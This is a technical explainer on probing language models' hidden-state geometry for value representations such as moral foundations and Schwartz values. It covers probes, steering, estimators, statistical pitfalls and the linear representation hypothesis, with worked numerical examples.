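# Embedding Geometry as a Probe of Value Representations in Language Models

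## What does it mean to look for values in a model's geometry?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It converts words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and everything it does afterwards is arithmetic on those vectors. One can picture a vector as an arrow from a fixed origin to a point in space, so that a collection of texts becomes a cloud of points. "Geometry" here means the distances between the points and the angles between the arrows.

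Researchers have found that some of the angles correspond to things people care about. In 2016, for example, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that gender bias in word vectors lay along particular directions, which one could then remove. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, cites that result as a precedent for looking for moral concepts in the same way. Researchers doing this work ask whether concepts such as loyalty or fairness have directions, and what follows if they do.

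### Why not ask the model?

Most studies of models' morality give the model a questionnaire or a scenario and score its written answer, which is easier than examining its geometry. But the answer also depends on things other than the moral question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflicts the same and varied how the story was told and how the verdict was requested. Surface noise affected the four models' verdicts fairly little, but changing the narrator's point of view affected them a great deal, and the form of the request often determined whether the narrator was blamed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which has models pick the worse of two situations, presents each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an option for its position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that an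 apparent difference in values can't be interpreted if an equivalent answer format would reverse it. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, so instability alone does not prove that a model has no underlying values.

A separate worry is that a model may only be imitating the moral arguments in its training text, since it can produce fluent ones whether or not it has stable values. Haas and colleagues named this the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives a reason to take the problem seriously. It graded the moral explanations of 13 models on a six-stage scale of moral development and found that they clustered in the two highest stages, whereas most human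 adults are at the fourth. Such uniformly high scores look more like a learned style than like the range of human reasoning, though they do not establish what the models compute.

A model's vectors give researchers a further kind of evidence about its values, beyond its answers. Researchers can alter a vector in the middle of a computation and see whether the answer changes. But this evidence doesn't automatically settle whether the model holds those values, because vectors also depend on the prompt, and a model that perfectly mimicked moral talk would still need vectors that track it.

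### One sentence, many vectors

A tokenizer splits the sentence "She returned the lost wallet" into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Assuming one token per word, this sentence has five. The model looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token. At this point, "lost" has the same vector as it would in "they lost the match".

The five vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention step, which brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. By the upper layers, the hidden state for "wallet" may represent something like "a thing that its finder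 gave back". Nobody assigns these roles to the layers, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each one contributes. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the hidden states for "She" are the same whether she returned the wallet or stole it. The hidden states for "wallet", the last word, can reflect the whole sentence.

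OLMo-2 1B, a small open model that Reblitz-Richardson studies, has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so our five tokens yield 80 hidden states. To represent the sentence as a single point, researchers have to choose a layer and reduce its five vectors to one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden state of the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens.

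The choice between a sentence's last-token vector and the average of its token vectors affects what is measured. Before the first layer, the last-token vectors of "She returned the lost wallet" and "She stole the lost wallet" are identical because both sentences end in "wallet", so any later difference must come from processing in the layers. The averages already differ at that point by one fifth of the difference between the stored vectors for "returned" and "stole", so they directly reflect word choice. The last-token vector also has a drawback, because training shapes it to predict the next word rather than to summarise the sentence.

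A researcher can also pass the sentence to a separate embedding model, a network trained to return one vector per text and to place texts with similar meanings near each other. These vectors are useful for search and for comparing documents, but findings about them apply to the embedding model. They do not show how a chatbot, which is a different network, produces its answers.

### Directions, projections and angles

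Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and someone proposed (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for honesty. This is a unit vector, meaning its length is 1. Let "She returned the lost wallet" be at (4, 3) and "She kept the lost wallet" at (4, −3).

The projection of a text onto the direction is its position along that arrow. We compute it by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 for the returned wallet and 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0 for the kept one. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of the text's vector. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosines are 0.96 and 0. A text at (8, 6) would have twice the returned wallet's projection, 9.6, but the same cosine, because its vector points the same way and is twice as long.

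Cosine also compares one direction with another. If the proposed direction for fairness were (0.8, 0.6), its cosine with honesty would be 0.96, which would cast doubt on whether the two directions represent separate values. Unlike in two dimensions, two directions picked at random from an even spread in 2,048 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. A cosine of 0.2 between two value directions can therefore reflect more than chance, but the vectors of real models are not spread evenly, so the comparison needs care.

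A value direction is a direction along which texts are supposed to differ in some value. Researchers usually obtain one by contrasting texts that show the value with texts that do not, and the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction at all goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Four tools recur in this work:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "about loyalty", from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. It gives each number in the vector a weight and adds up the results, so its weights themselves form a direction.
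- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Adding two units of the honesty direction moves (4, 3) to (5.2, 4.6).
- Directional ablation subtracts whatever lies along the direction. It moves (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84), whose projection on honesty is 0, and leaves the rest of the vector alone.
- A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Yu and colleagues use such features to break a broad moral direction into smaller parts.

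### Where the list of values comes from

Nobody can look for values without a list of them, and most of this research borrows its list from psychology.

According to Moral Foundations Theory, human moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, compare these concerns to taste receptors, a small set that people share and on which cultures build very different cuisines. Their original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each responds to an old problem of social life. Loyalty, for example, arose from the need to form cohesive coalitions. Sports teams and nations now trigger it, and its characteristic emotions are group pride and rage at traitors. The theory is descriptive, so it doesn't imply that loyalty is good or bad. Its proponents expected the list to change. Haidt suggested liberty as a sixth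 foundation, so Reblitz-Richardson trains six probes. The theory's opponents believe morality has a single basis, usually justice or harm, which would suggest one moral direction in a model's geometry rather than several.

The theory also sorts the foundations into two categories. Care and fairness are individualizing foundations, which protect individual people, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are binding foundations, which hold groups together. In a model's geometry, care should therefore lie nearer to fairness than to authority. However, the evidence for the two categories is weaker than the evidence for the foundations themselves. In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) analysed questionnaires from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. The data clearly supported six foundations (the newer questionnaire splits fairness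 into equality and proportionality) but only weakly supported the two categories. If a model's vectors don't show these categories, the theory may be wrong about them.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers more than morality. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and apply across situations, and distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle because pursuing one value tends to serve some of the others and obstruct the rest. One axis sets openness to change against conservation, and the other sets self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Universalism sits next to benevolence and opposite power. A later version of the theory, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues in *Refining the theory of basic individual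 values*, divides the same circle into 19 values. Because the circle arranges values by angle, it can be compared with the directions of vectors. *Steering Geometry*, by Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), makes this comparison, on the reasoning that compatible values should have similar directions and conflicting values opposed ones.

### Four claims about loyalty

Imagine that a probe tells sentences about loyalty from other sentences nineteen times out of twenty. People who hear of this may conclude any of the following:

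1. The model's vectors carry information that correlates with the label "loyalty".
2. The vectors encode the concept of loyalty.
3. The model uses that encoding to produce its output.
4. The model holds loyalty as a value.

The probe's success shows only the correlation. Perhaps the loyal sentences contained "team" and "stood by" more often than the others, and the probe picked up those words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar case with truth. Probes that separated true from false statements did badly on negated versions of those statements, even after training on all the originals and on other negated sentences. They had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere.

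To encode the concept of loyalty, a vector has to do more than vary with the label. It should respond to loyalty even when the wording changes, and it should also be capable of misrepresenting loyalty. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property, alongside information and use. Suppose a sentence describes a man who stays with a gang only because it is holding his brother hostage. If the vector for that sentence leads the rest of the network to treat it as a case of loyalty, the network has misrepresented the sentence. If the vector were merely correlated with loyalty, the same case would not be an error, only an exception that slightly weakened the correlation.

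A linear probe cannot show that a model uses the information it encodes. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format makes it easy to read off, and whether the system in fact uses it. A linear probe gives evidence about the format. In one of their examples, a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of an image network trained only to name objects, not to report their pose. A language model's vectors could likewise encode loyalty without the model using it. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by ablating the loyalty direction and checking whether the model still answers questions about loyalty correctly.

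Philosophers disagree about whether an encoding that the model does not use counts as a representation. It does not fully qualify under Harding's criteria, while Baker and colleagues allow several senses of "representation" for different research purposes. The choice of term matters little as long as it is clear which experiment someone has done.

A model might use its encoding of loyalty to label sentences, or to write a convincing speech for a medieval vassal, and still give loyalty no weight in its own choices. If a user asked whether to report a friend who has stolen from a charity, the model might weigh the harm to the charity and the risk to the user but not the friendship. Similarly, an anthropologist can explain a code of vengeance in detail without feeling any pull to avenge anybody. On Schwartz's account, values form an order of priority and guide action through trade-offs. In this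 sense, a model holds loyalty as a value if loyalty regularly affects what it chooses when other values compete, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

That is a claim about the whole system, and Harding explicitly confines the three criteria to components. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies a further, practical obstacle. Probing suits belief-like states, but it does not obviously extend to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Researchers can train a probe for sentences about loyalty because people can read the sentences and label them. To train a probe for whether the model values loyalty, they would need examples in which they already knew that it did.

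## How is a value direction computed?

Researchers estimate a value direction from two sets of texts that differ in the value. They run the texts through a model, choose a layer and a way of reducing each text to one vector, and apply a formula to the two resulting sets of vectors. Then they test the direction on texts they didn't use to compute it. Two teams can make sensible choices at every step and still get directions that both sort sentences well but lie more than 50 degrees apart. This difference hardly matters for sorting sentences, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the angle between two value directions, such as loyalty and fairness.

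### An axis between two words

The simplest method doesn't require sentences. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) took word vectors from GloVe, a model that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers, and subtracted the vector for "small" from the vector for "large". The difference is an axis of size, and projecting "horse" and "tiger" onto it places both animals on a scale. The distance between the vectors for "dolphin" and "alligator" can't show that the animals are similar in size, because it also reflects differences in how clever and how dangerous they are. The team built axes for 17 features. For many kinds of object, the projections predicted the ratings of people who placed each item on a slider between the same opposites.

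The idea comes from Osgood's semantic differential, a method from psychology in which people mark a word such as "love" at one of seven positions between opposites such as rivalry and friendship. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) applied the method to word vectors in *The POLAR Framework*, using 1,468 pairs of antonyms.

An axis of loyalty would likewise be "loyal" minus "disloyal". But one pair of words gives a poor estimate of an axis. For size, Grand and colleagues used three words at each end ("large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny") and averaged the nine possible differences. On average, one difference had a cosine of only 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.095 with the axis of another feature. The differences therefore share something, but each also contains a lot that is specific to its two words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible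 Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in sex, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. They also point out that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Similarly, most descriptions of loyal acts have no single word that conveys the loyalty, which is why researchers usually work with whole texts.

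### Choosing what to contrast

Reblitz-Richardson used sentence pairs written by a language model, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Filtering reduced 1,200 candidate pairs to 40 for each of the six foundations. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction from 32 of each foundation's pairs and tested it on the other 8.

A loyalty direction can be computed by contrasting loyal texts with neutral ones. It then captures everything that separates the two, including general moral language and emotional charge as well as loyalty. Contrasting loyalty with betrayal removes the topic, since both kinds of text are about people's obligations to their group. This leaves the difference between meeting those obligations and violating them, probably along with much general approval and disapproval. Contrasting loyalty with other values removes what all values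 have in common and leaves what is distinctive about loyalty.

The choice of comparison texts can reverse the apparent relation between two values. Suppose that texts about care, fairness and loyalty have the average vectors (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and that neutral texts average (0, 0, 0). If we subtract the neutral average, the care direction is (2, 1, 1) and the fairness direction is (1, 2, 1), with a cosine of 0.83. If we instead subtract the average of the other two values, care becomes (1, −0.5, −0.5) and fairness becomes (−0.5, 1, −0.5), with a cosine of −0.5. Care and fairness look similar in the first case and opposed in the second, although the model's vectors are the same in both.

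Reusing one set of neutral texts for several concepts has a similar effect, because it subtracts the same average from each one. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with six largely unrelated concepts, including tense, grammatical number and topic. The average cosine between their directions was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when all six shared a single pool of 40.

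Matched pairs are attractive because taking the difference within a pair cancels whatever its two members share (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). But closer matching doesn't always give a better direction. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates correct computer programs from faulty ones. A direction computed from pairs that differed only in one inserted bug told correct programs from faulty ones 83.3 percent of the time in new pairs of the same kind. When they used it to pick the correct program out of four independently written candidates in BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Directions from loosely matched pairs, in which the faulty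 program was a separate attempt at the task, reached 56.7 percent. Code correctness is not a value, but the procedure is the same, and the result suggests that a direction fitted to "She stood by her friend" and "She stood by her fence" could fail on a story about friendship.

The wording around the texts also affects the direction. A researcher can show the model a sentence on its own, ask it to consider how much loyalty the sentence contains, or instruct it to write something loyal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven types of prompt for the same target behaviours. The prompts produced clearly different directions that steered the model about equally well.

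### Choosing a layer and pooling the tokens

Neither the last token's hidden state nor the average over all tokens seems to represent a text better in general. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two on two sets of programming tasks, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. On BigCodeBench, the four models picked the correct program 71 to 77 percent of the time with averaging, against 48 to 54 percent with the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65 to 75 percent against 50 to 64 percent.

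A researcher can choose the layer in advance or select it by comparing results across layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer a little before the middle of each of three models and tried nine other depths afterwards. Averaged over their concepts, which included truthfulness and sentiment, the chosen layer scored within 0.004 of the best one on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ribeiro's team instead set aside a group of tasks as a validation set and used the layer that did best on it.

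### The estimators

Write μ₁ for the average vector of the texts that show the value and μ₀ for the average of the contrasting texts.

The difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, points from the average embedding of texts without the value to the average embedding of texts with it. Computing it requires no training. It includes every systematic difference between the two sets, even differences in word frequency. Nguyen and Leng propose a variant that scales each pair's difference to length 1 before summing, so that a few pairs with very large differences can't dominate the result.

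The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To compute it, one pools the vectors h of all the texts, subtracts their average, and finds the unit vector u that maximizes the variance of the projections u·h. This method uses no labels, so it gives a value direction only if the value is the biggest difference among the texts. If half of the texts are long and half are short, the first component may well represent length.

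A related method takes the first principal component of the differences within pairs, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, where hᵢ⁺ is the vector of the text with the value and hᵢ⁻ is the vector of its partner. The subtraction removes anything the two texts share. The component has no natural sign, so labelled examples are needed to determine which end means "more loyal". Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every pair runs in the same order, that average is the difference in means, so this step removes what the differences have in common, and the component describes only how they vary around it. Reversing a random half of the pairs beforehand avoids this problem.

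In practice, the difference in means often does better. It was the only choice that Ribeiro and colleagues could recommend for both sets of programming tasks. Reblitz-Richardson found that the first component of the paired differences explained only 8 to 11 percent of their variance, classified sentences poorly and had cosines of 0.07 to 0.26 with the probe directions. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to having only 32 pairs per foundation. If the software also centred the differences without reversing any, it would have subtracted their mean, which would explain part of the failure.

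Probe weights most often come from logistic regression, which assigns a text with vector h the probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) of showing the value. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction w is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two predictions. When both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the ideal weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the texts of one class vary along each axis and how these variations are related. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions along which the classes spread widely, so the weights can differ in direction from the difference in means.

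### One data set, different directions

A two-dimensional example shows how large this turn can be. Suppose loyal texts have the average vector (3, 2) and neutral texts (1, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 1). Within each class, the texts have a variance of 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated. The first axis might be sentence length. Loyal texts have longer sentences on average, but length varies so much within both classes that it is a poor guide to which class a given text belongs to. The difference in means on the second axis is half as large, but it separates the classes much more reliably.

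Dividing each coordinate of the difference in means by that coordinate's variance gives the best classifier's direction, (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). Its cosine with the difference in means is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 4) / (2.24 × 4.03) = 0.55, so the two directions are about 56 degrees apart. The following table compares them with the first principal component of the same texts. The accuracies hold for bell-shaped classes of equal size and a cut-off halfway between the means.

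| Estimator | Direction | Angle to the difference in means | New texts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (1, 0.11) | 20° | 70% |
| Difference in means | (2, 1) | 0° | 73% |
| Best linear classifier | (0.5, 4) | 56° | 87% |

All three directions are valid and separate the classes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the classifier's direction a filter, from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference in means a pattern, along which the vectors move when the concept changes. Multiplying the filter (0.5, 4) by the two variances gives the pattern (2, 1). The filter is better for detecting loyalty, but the pattern seems better for adding it to a hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the two and found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means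 than the best direction for detection.

Angles are harder to interpret, because the two estimators can give conflicting results about whether two values are related. Suppose fairness has the same spread as loyalty and a difference in means of (2, −1). The cosine between the two differences in means is 0.6, which suggests that the values are related. But the best classifiers point along (0.5, 4) for loyalty and (0.5, −4) for fairness, and their cosine of −0.97 suggests that the values are opposites. The differences in means are similar because both sets of texts are longer than neutral ones, and the classifiers give little weight to length.

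Real cases are less extreme. Reblitz-Richardson computed each foundation's direction from probe weights and from differences in means, and found average cosines between the two of 0.67 to 0.72, or angles of 44 to 48 degrees. The choice of method also changed how close the foundations appeared to each other. At the first layer, their average cosine was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences in means. An angle between two values is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

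Even the classifier's direction can vary. With fewer texts than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to every variance before inverting. A very large λ gives the difference in means, and smaller values move the direction away from it. In the example, setting λ to the average of the two variances, 2.125, gives a direction about 26 degrees from the difference in means. In ordinary probes, a penalty on large weights plays a similar role, so the angle between the classifier's direction and the difference in means depends partly on a setting that many readers would ignore as a technical detail.

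### The common component and mean-centring

A model's vectors for unrelated texts tend to point in broadly the same direction because they share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though their second coordinates are opposite. Mean-centring subtracts the average of a set of vectors from each vector in the set. Here the average is (10, 0), so the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine becomes −1.

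A difference in means needs no such correction, because the common component is in both averages and cancels. But value directions can still share a component with each other, as those for care and fairness did when each was contrasted with neutral text. To see what distinguishes the values, researchers may then subtract the mean of the directions from each one.

Centring can itself make values look opposed. Centred vectors add up to zero. If there are k of them, each of length 1, the squared length of their sum is k plus the k(k − 1) cosines between ordered pairs. This total must be 0, so the average cosine is −1/(k − 1), whatever the vectors represent. The result is exact when the centred vectors are equally long and approximate when their lengths are similar. The average is −0.2 for six moral foundations and −0.11 for Schwartz's ten values. For three values it is −0.5, which explains the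 apparent opposition between care and fairness, because contrasting each value with the average of the others is the same as centring, apart from a change of scale. For two vectors it is −1, the cosine found between the two texts above.

A negative cosine between two centred value directions therefore suggests that the values conflict only if it is clearly below −1/(k − 1). For six foundations this average is −0.2, so a pair at −0.05 is closer than average. Centring also removes a dimension, so six centred directions can span at most five. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the six foundation directions span five dimensions at every layer, but random directions do too after centring, so the result only rules out that the six have collapsed into one or two dimensions.

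### How well do 64 sentences fix a direction?

Reblitz-Richardson computes each foundation direction, which has 2,048 numbers, from 64 sentences arranged in 32 pairs. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 64 points under almost any labeling, so perfect accuracy on the training texts is no evidence that the direction represents the foundation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts it tested. Many boundaries separate the examples equally well, and the training procedure determines which one is found, generally approaching the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

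Accuracy on new texts is evidence that a direction carries information, but it doesn't show that the direction is precise. Suppose each coordinate varies independently within a class, with a variance of 1. The average of 32 texts then has an error variance of 1/32 in each coordinate, and the difference between two such averages has an error variance of 1/16. Over 2,048 coordinates this adds up to 128, so the error vector is about 11.3 long (the square root of 128). If the true difference between the classes were also 11.3 long, the classes would be more than eleven standard deviations apart, and the estimated direction would classify new texts almost perfectly. But it would point about 45 degrees away from the true direction, because a random error in so many dimensions is nearly at a right angle to it. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which changes the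 numbers, but a probe can still classify texts almost perfectly when its direction is far from the true one.

A difference in means becomes more reliable with more texts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random texts and the set of texts that show the concept is fixed. This result covers only the error from the random texts. Neutral sentences are easy to collect, but adding a thousand of them does not reduce the error from having only 32 sentences that show loyalty.

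Resampling estimates the noise without new data. Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, retrained the probe, and computed the cosine between the new direction and the original. A direction counted as stable if its cosine averaged above 0.8 over 200 rounds. Most directions in layers 0 to 5 fell short, averaging 0.74 to 0.80, while nearly all directions from layer 6 upwards passed.

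The threshold is more lenient than it looks. A resample contains about 64 percent of the original pairs, so it agrees with the original to some extent even when the pairs contain no signal. For a difference in means in this many dimensions, the expected cosine is about 0.71 for pure noise and about 0.82 for the estimate above that was 45 degrees off. These figures don't apply exactly to probe weights, which follow a different formula, but a score slightly above 0.8 is compatible with a large error in the angles.

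A stricter test is to build the direction twice, from texts with nothing in common, and compare the results. Pure noise would score about 0. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. The direction for anger from half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the direction for anger from the other half, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. The data therefore barely distinguish the two emotions, although 0.60 alone might suggest that the model represents them as related but distinct. For sadness, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. When directions for different emotions were built from the same speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity came from the shared voices. Value directions could also look too similar if one author, or one language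 model, wrote all the sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson's data allow a rough version of this comparison. Directions computed from 30 published vignettes about the foundations, written by other researchers, had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the directions from the original pairs. All six cosines were positive, which would be unlikely by chance, and five vignettes per foundation is a very small sample. Still, the angles between foundations were calculated from directions that only weakly matched those from a different set of texts.

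### The best of sixteen layers

New texts are also needed to guard against the bias introduced by choosing the best layer. Reblitz-Richardson tested each foundation's probe on 16 sentences at each of 16 layers, and every foundation reached 100 percent at its best layer. A probe with a true accuracy of 90 percent at every layer would have an 18.5 percent chance of getting all 16 sentences right at any one layer. If the layers were independent, it would have a 96 percent chance of a perfect score at one or more of them. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real chance is lower, but the best of many noisy scores still tends to overstate the true accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the perfect scores as showing that the foundations are easy to decode, and notes that 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79 percent.

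The remedy is to choose the layer on validation texts and report the accuracy on others. On BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and colleagues' directions from loosely matched programs scored 56.7 percent with the layer chosen on validation data and 61.6 percent with the layer that did best on the test itself. Validation texts help only if they resemble the texts on which the direction will be used. For the directions from single-bug pairs, choosing the layer on further single-bug pairs gave the 19.6 percent mentioned above, while choosing it on BigCodeBench's own candidates gave 32.9 percent.

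## What must be true for geometry to reveal meaning?

Even if a researcher could estimate the directions for loyalty and fairness from matched texts without any noise, the angle between them might not be informative about either concept. It is informative only if four assumptions hold. The model's training text must carry the meaning of moral words, and the model must represent both concepts as directions in its space rather than as curves or regions. Angles must also mean something beyond the fact that a flat boundary separates the texts, and a direction found in one kind of text must work in others. The assumption about angles is the shakiest, and most claims about how a model arranges values depend on it.

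### Meaning from use

A language model learns about loyalty only from text, so its vectors can reflect the concept only to the extent that people write differently about loyal acts than about other acts. This reasoning relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings.

A value direction has to separate opposites, but opposites often appear in similar contexts. "Loyal" and "disloyal", for example, both fit into "He was always ___ to the party". Their contexts do differ in subtler ways, since people praise the loyal and punish the disloyal. This is one way that a direction meant to capture loyalty also comes to reflect general approval.

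The geometry also depends on how often concepts appear together in the training text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes experiments by Merullo and colleagues, who tested whether a linear map could turn a model's vector for a subject into its vector for a related object. The map worked for relations whose members often appear together, such as a country and its capital. It failed for relations whose members appear together less often, such as a company and its chief executive, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well. The absence of a linear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. A value that people write about constantly could also show a clearer linear pattern than an obscure one just because it appears more often.

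### Directions, circles and regions

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that the term's meaning varies. The hypothesis can cover every feature that a network uses (the strong form) or some of them (the weak form).

The strong form is false. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models arrange numbers in a spiral. Representing the order of the days takes two coordinates, because projecting the circle onto a single direction puts days from opposite sides at nearly the same point. If a model reproduced the Schwartz circle, each value could still have its own direction, but representing the order of the values would take a plane.

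The weak form has the opposite defect because it can't be refuted. Its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that a testable claim should name the model, layer, feature and texts, and state whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. "Models represent loyalty linearly" is too general to meet this standard, but "A linear probe on layer 8 of this model labels these vignettes with under 10 percent error" would meet it as a claim about formation.

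A concept might also be a region. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats a concept as the set of points that satisfy several attributes at once. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a bird is whatever lies above the thresholds for flying, having feathers and laying eggs. Loyalty might similarly require both an obligation to a group and some personal sacrifice. If these are two axes, each with a threshold of 0, a man who sacrifices a great deal for strangers to whom he owes nothing might be at (−1, 5), outside the region, and a friend who keeps a small promise at (1, 1), inside it. On a single direction halfway between the axes, the man scores 2.8 and the friend 1.4, so the direction wrongly ranks the man as more loyal. Xiong reports evidence for such regions among animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition, but did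 not test values.

Sometimes a concept looks nonlinear only because researchers have labelled the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but reached 99 percent when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A model might likewise have a clear linear direction for loyalty to the narrator's side but not for loyalty in general.

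### Three claims and two kinds of vector

Even for a single concept, "linear" can mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three claims:

- Subspace: pairs that differ only in the concept have parallel differences, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the probability that the concept is present.
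- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues start from the last step of a language model. By then, the model has turned the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). It also stores an output vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next. A word's score is the inner product λ(x)·γ(y), and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

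They define a concept as anything that can vary in the output while everything else stays the same. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Sex and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change from English to both at once.

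A concept W has a word-side direction γ_W if, for every pair of words that differ only in W, the difference between their vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W. For example, if W is gender, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is the difference between their scores, λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ_W. So γ_W works as a probe on context vectors λ(x).

Intervention requires a direction on the context side. "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England" give different odds for the sex of later words but should not differ on any separable concept. The difference between their vectors gives λ_W, which has a positive inner product with γ_W and an inner product of 0 with the direction γ_Z of every separable concept Z. Adding λ_W to a context's vector therefore raises the odds of W without changing those of Z. Each concept has one direction for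 measuring it and another for changing it, much like the filter and the pattern in the previous section.

These theorems assume that the concept is visible in the next word, which is reasonable for sex, tense or language. But whether a story describes a loyal act rarely depends on any one word, so the theorems apply to loyalty only in special cases, such as when a prompt asks the model to answer "loyal" or "disloyal".

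### Predictions do not fix the angles

Training adjusts a model according to its probabilities, which depend on the vectors only through the inner products λ·γ. If we replace every word vector γ by Aγ and every context vector λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, the new inner product is λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ. Every prediction stays the same, although A can stretch and shear the space so that most angles change. Adding one fixed vector to all the word vectors doesn't affect predictions either, because it changes all the scores in a given context by the same amount.

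Suppose that "kind" minus "cruel" is (1, 1) and "fair" minus "unfair" is (1, −0.5). Their cosine is (1 − 0.5) / (1.41 × 1.12) = 0.32, which suggests that care and fairness are mildly related. If we double the second coordinate of every word vector and halve the second coordinate of every context vector, the differences become (1, 2) and (1, −1). Their cosine is then (1 − 2) / (2.24 × 1.41) = −0.32, which suggests that the two values conflict.

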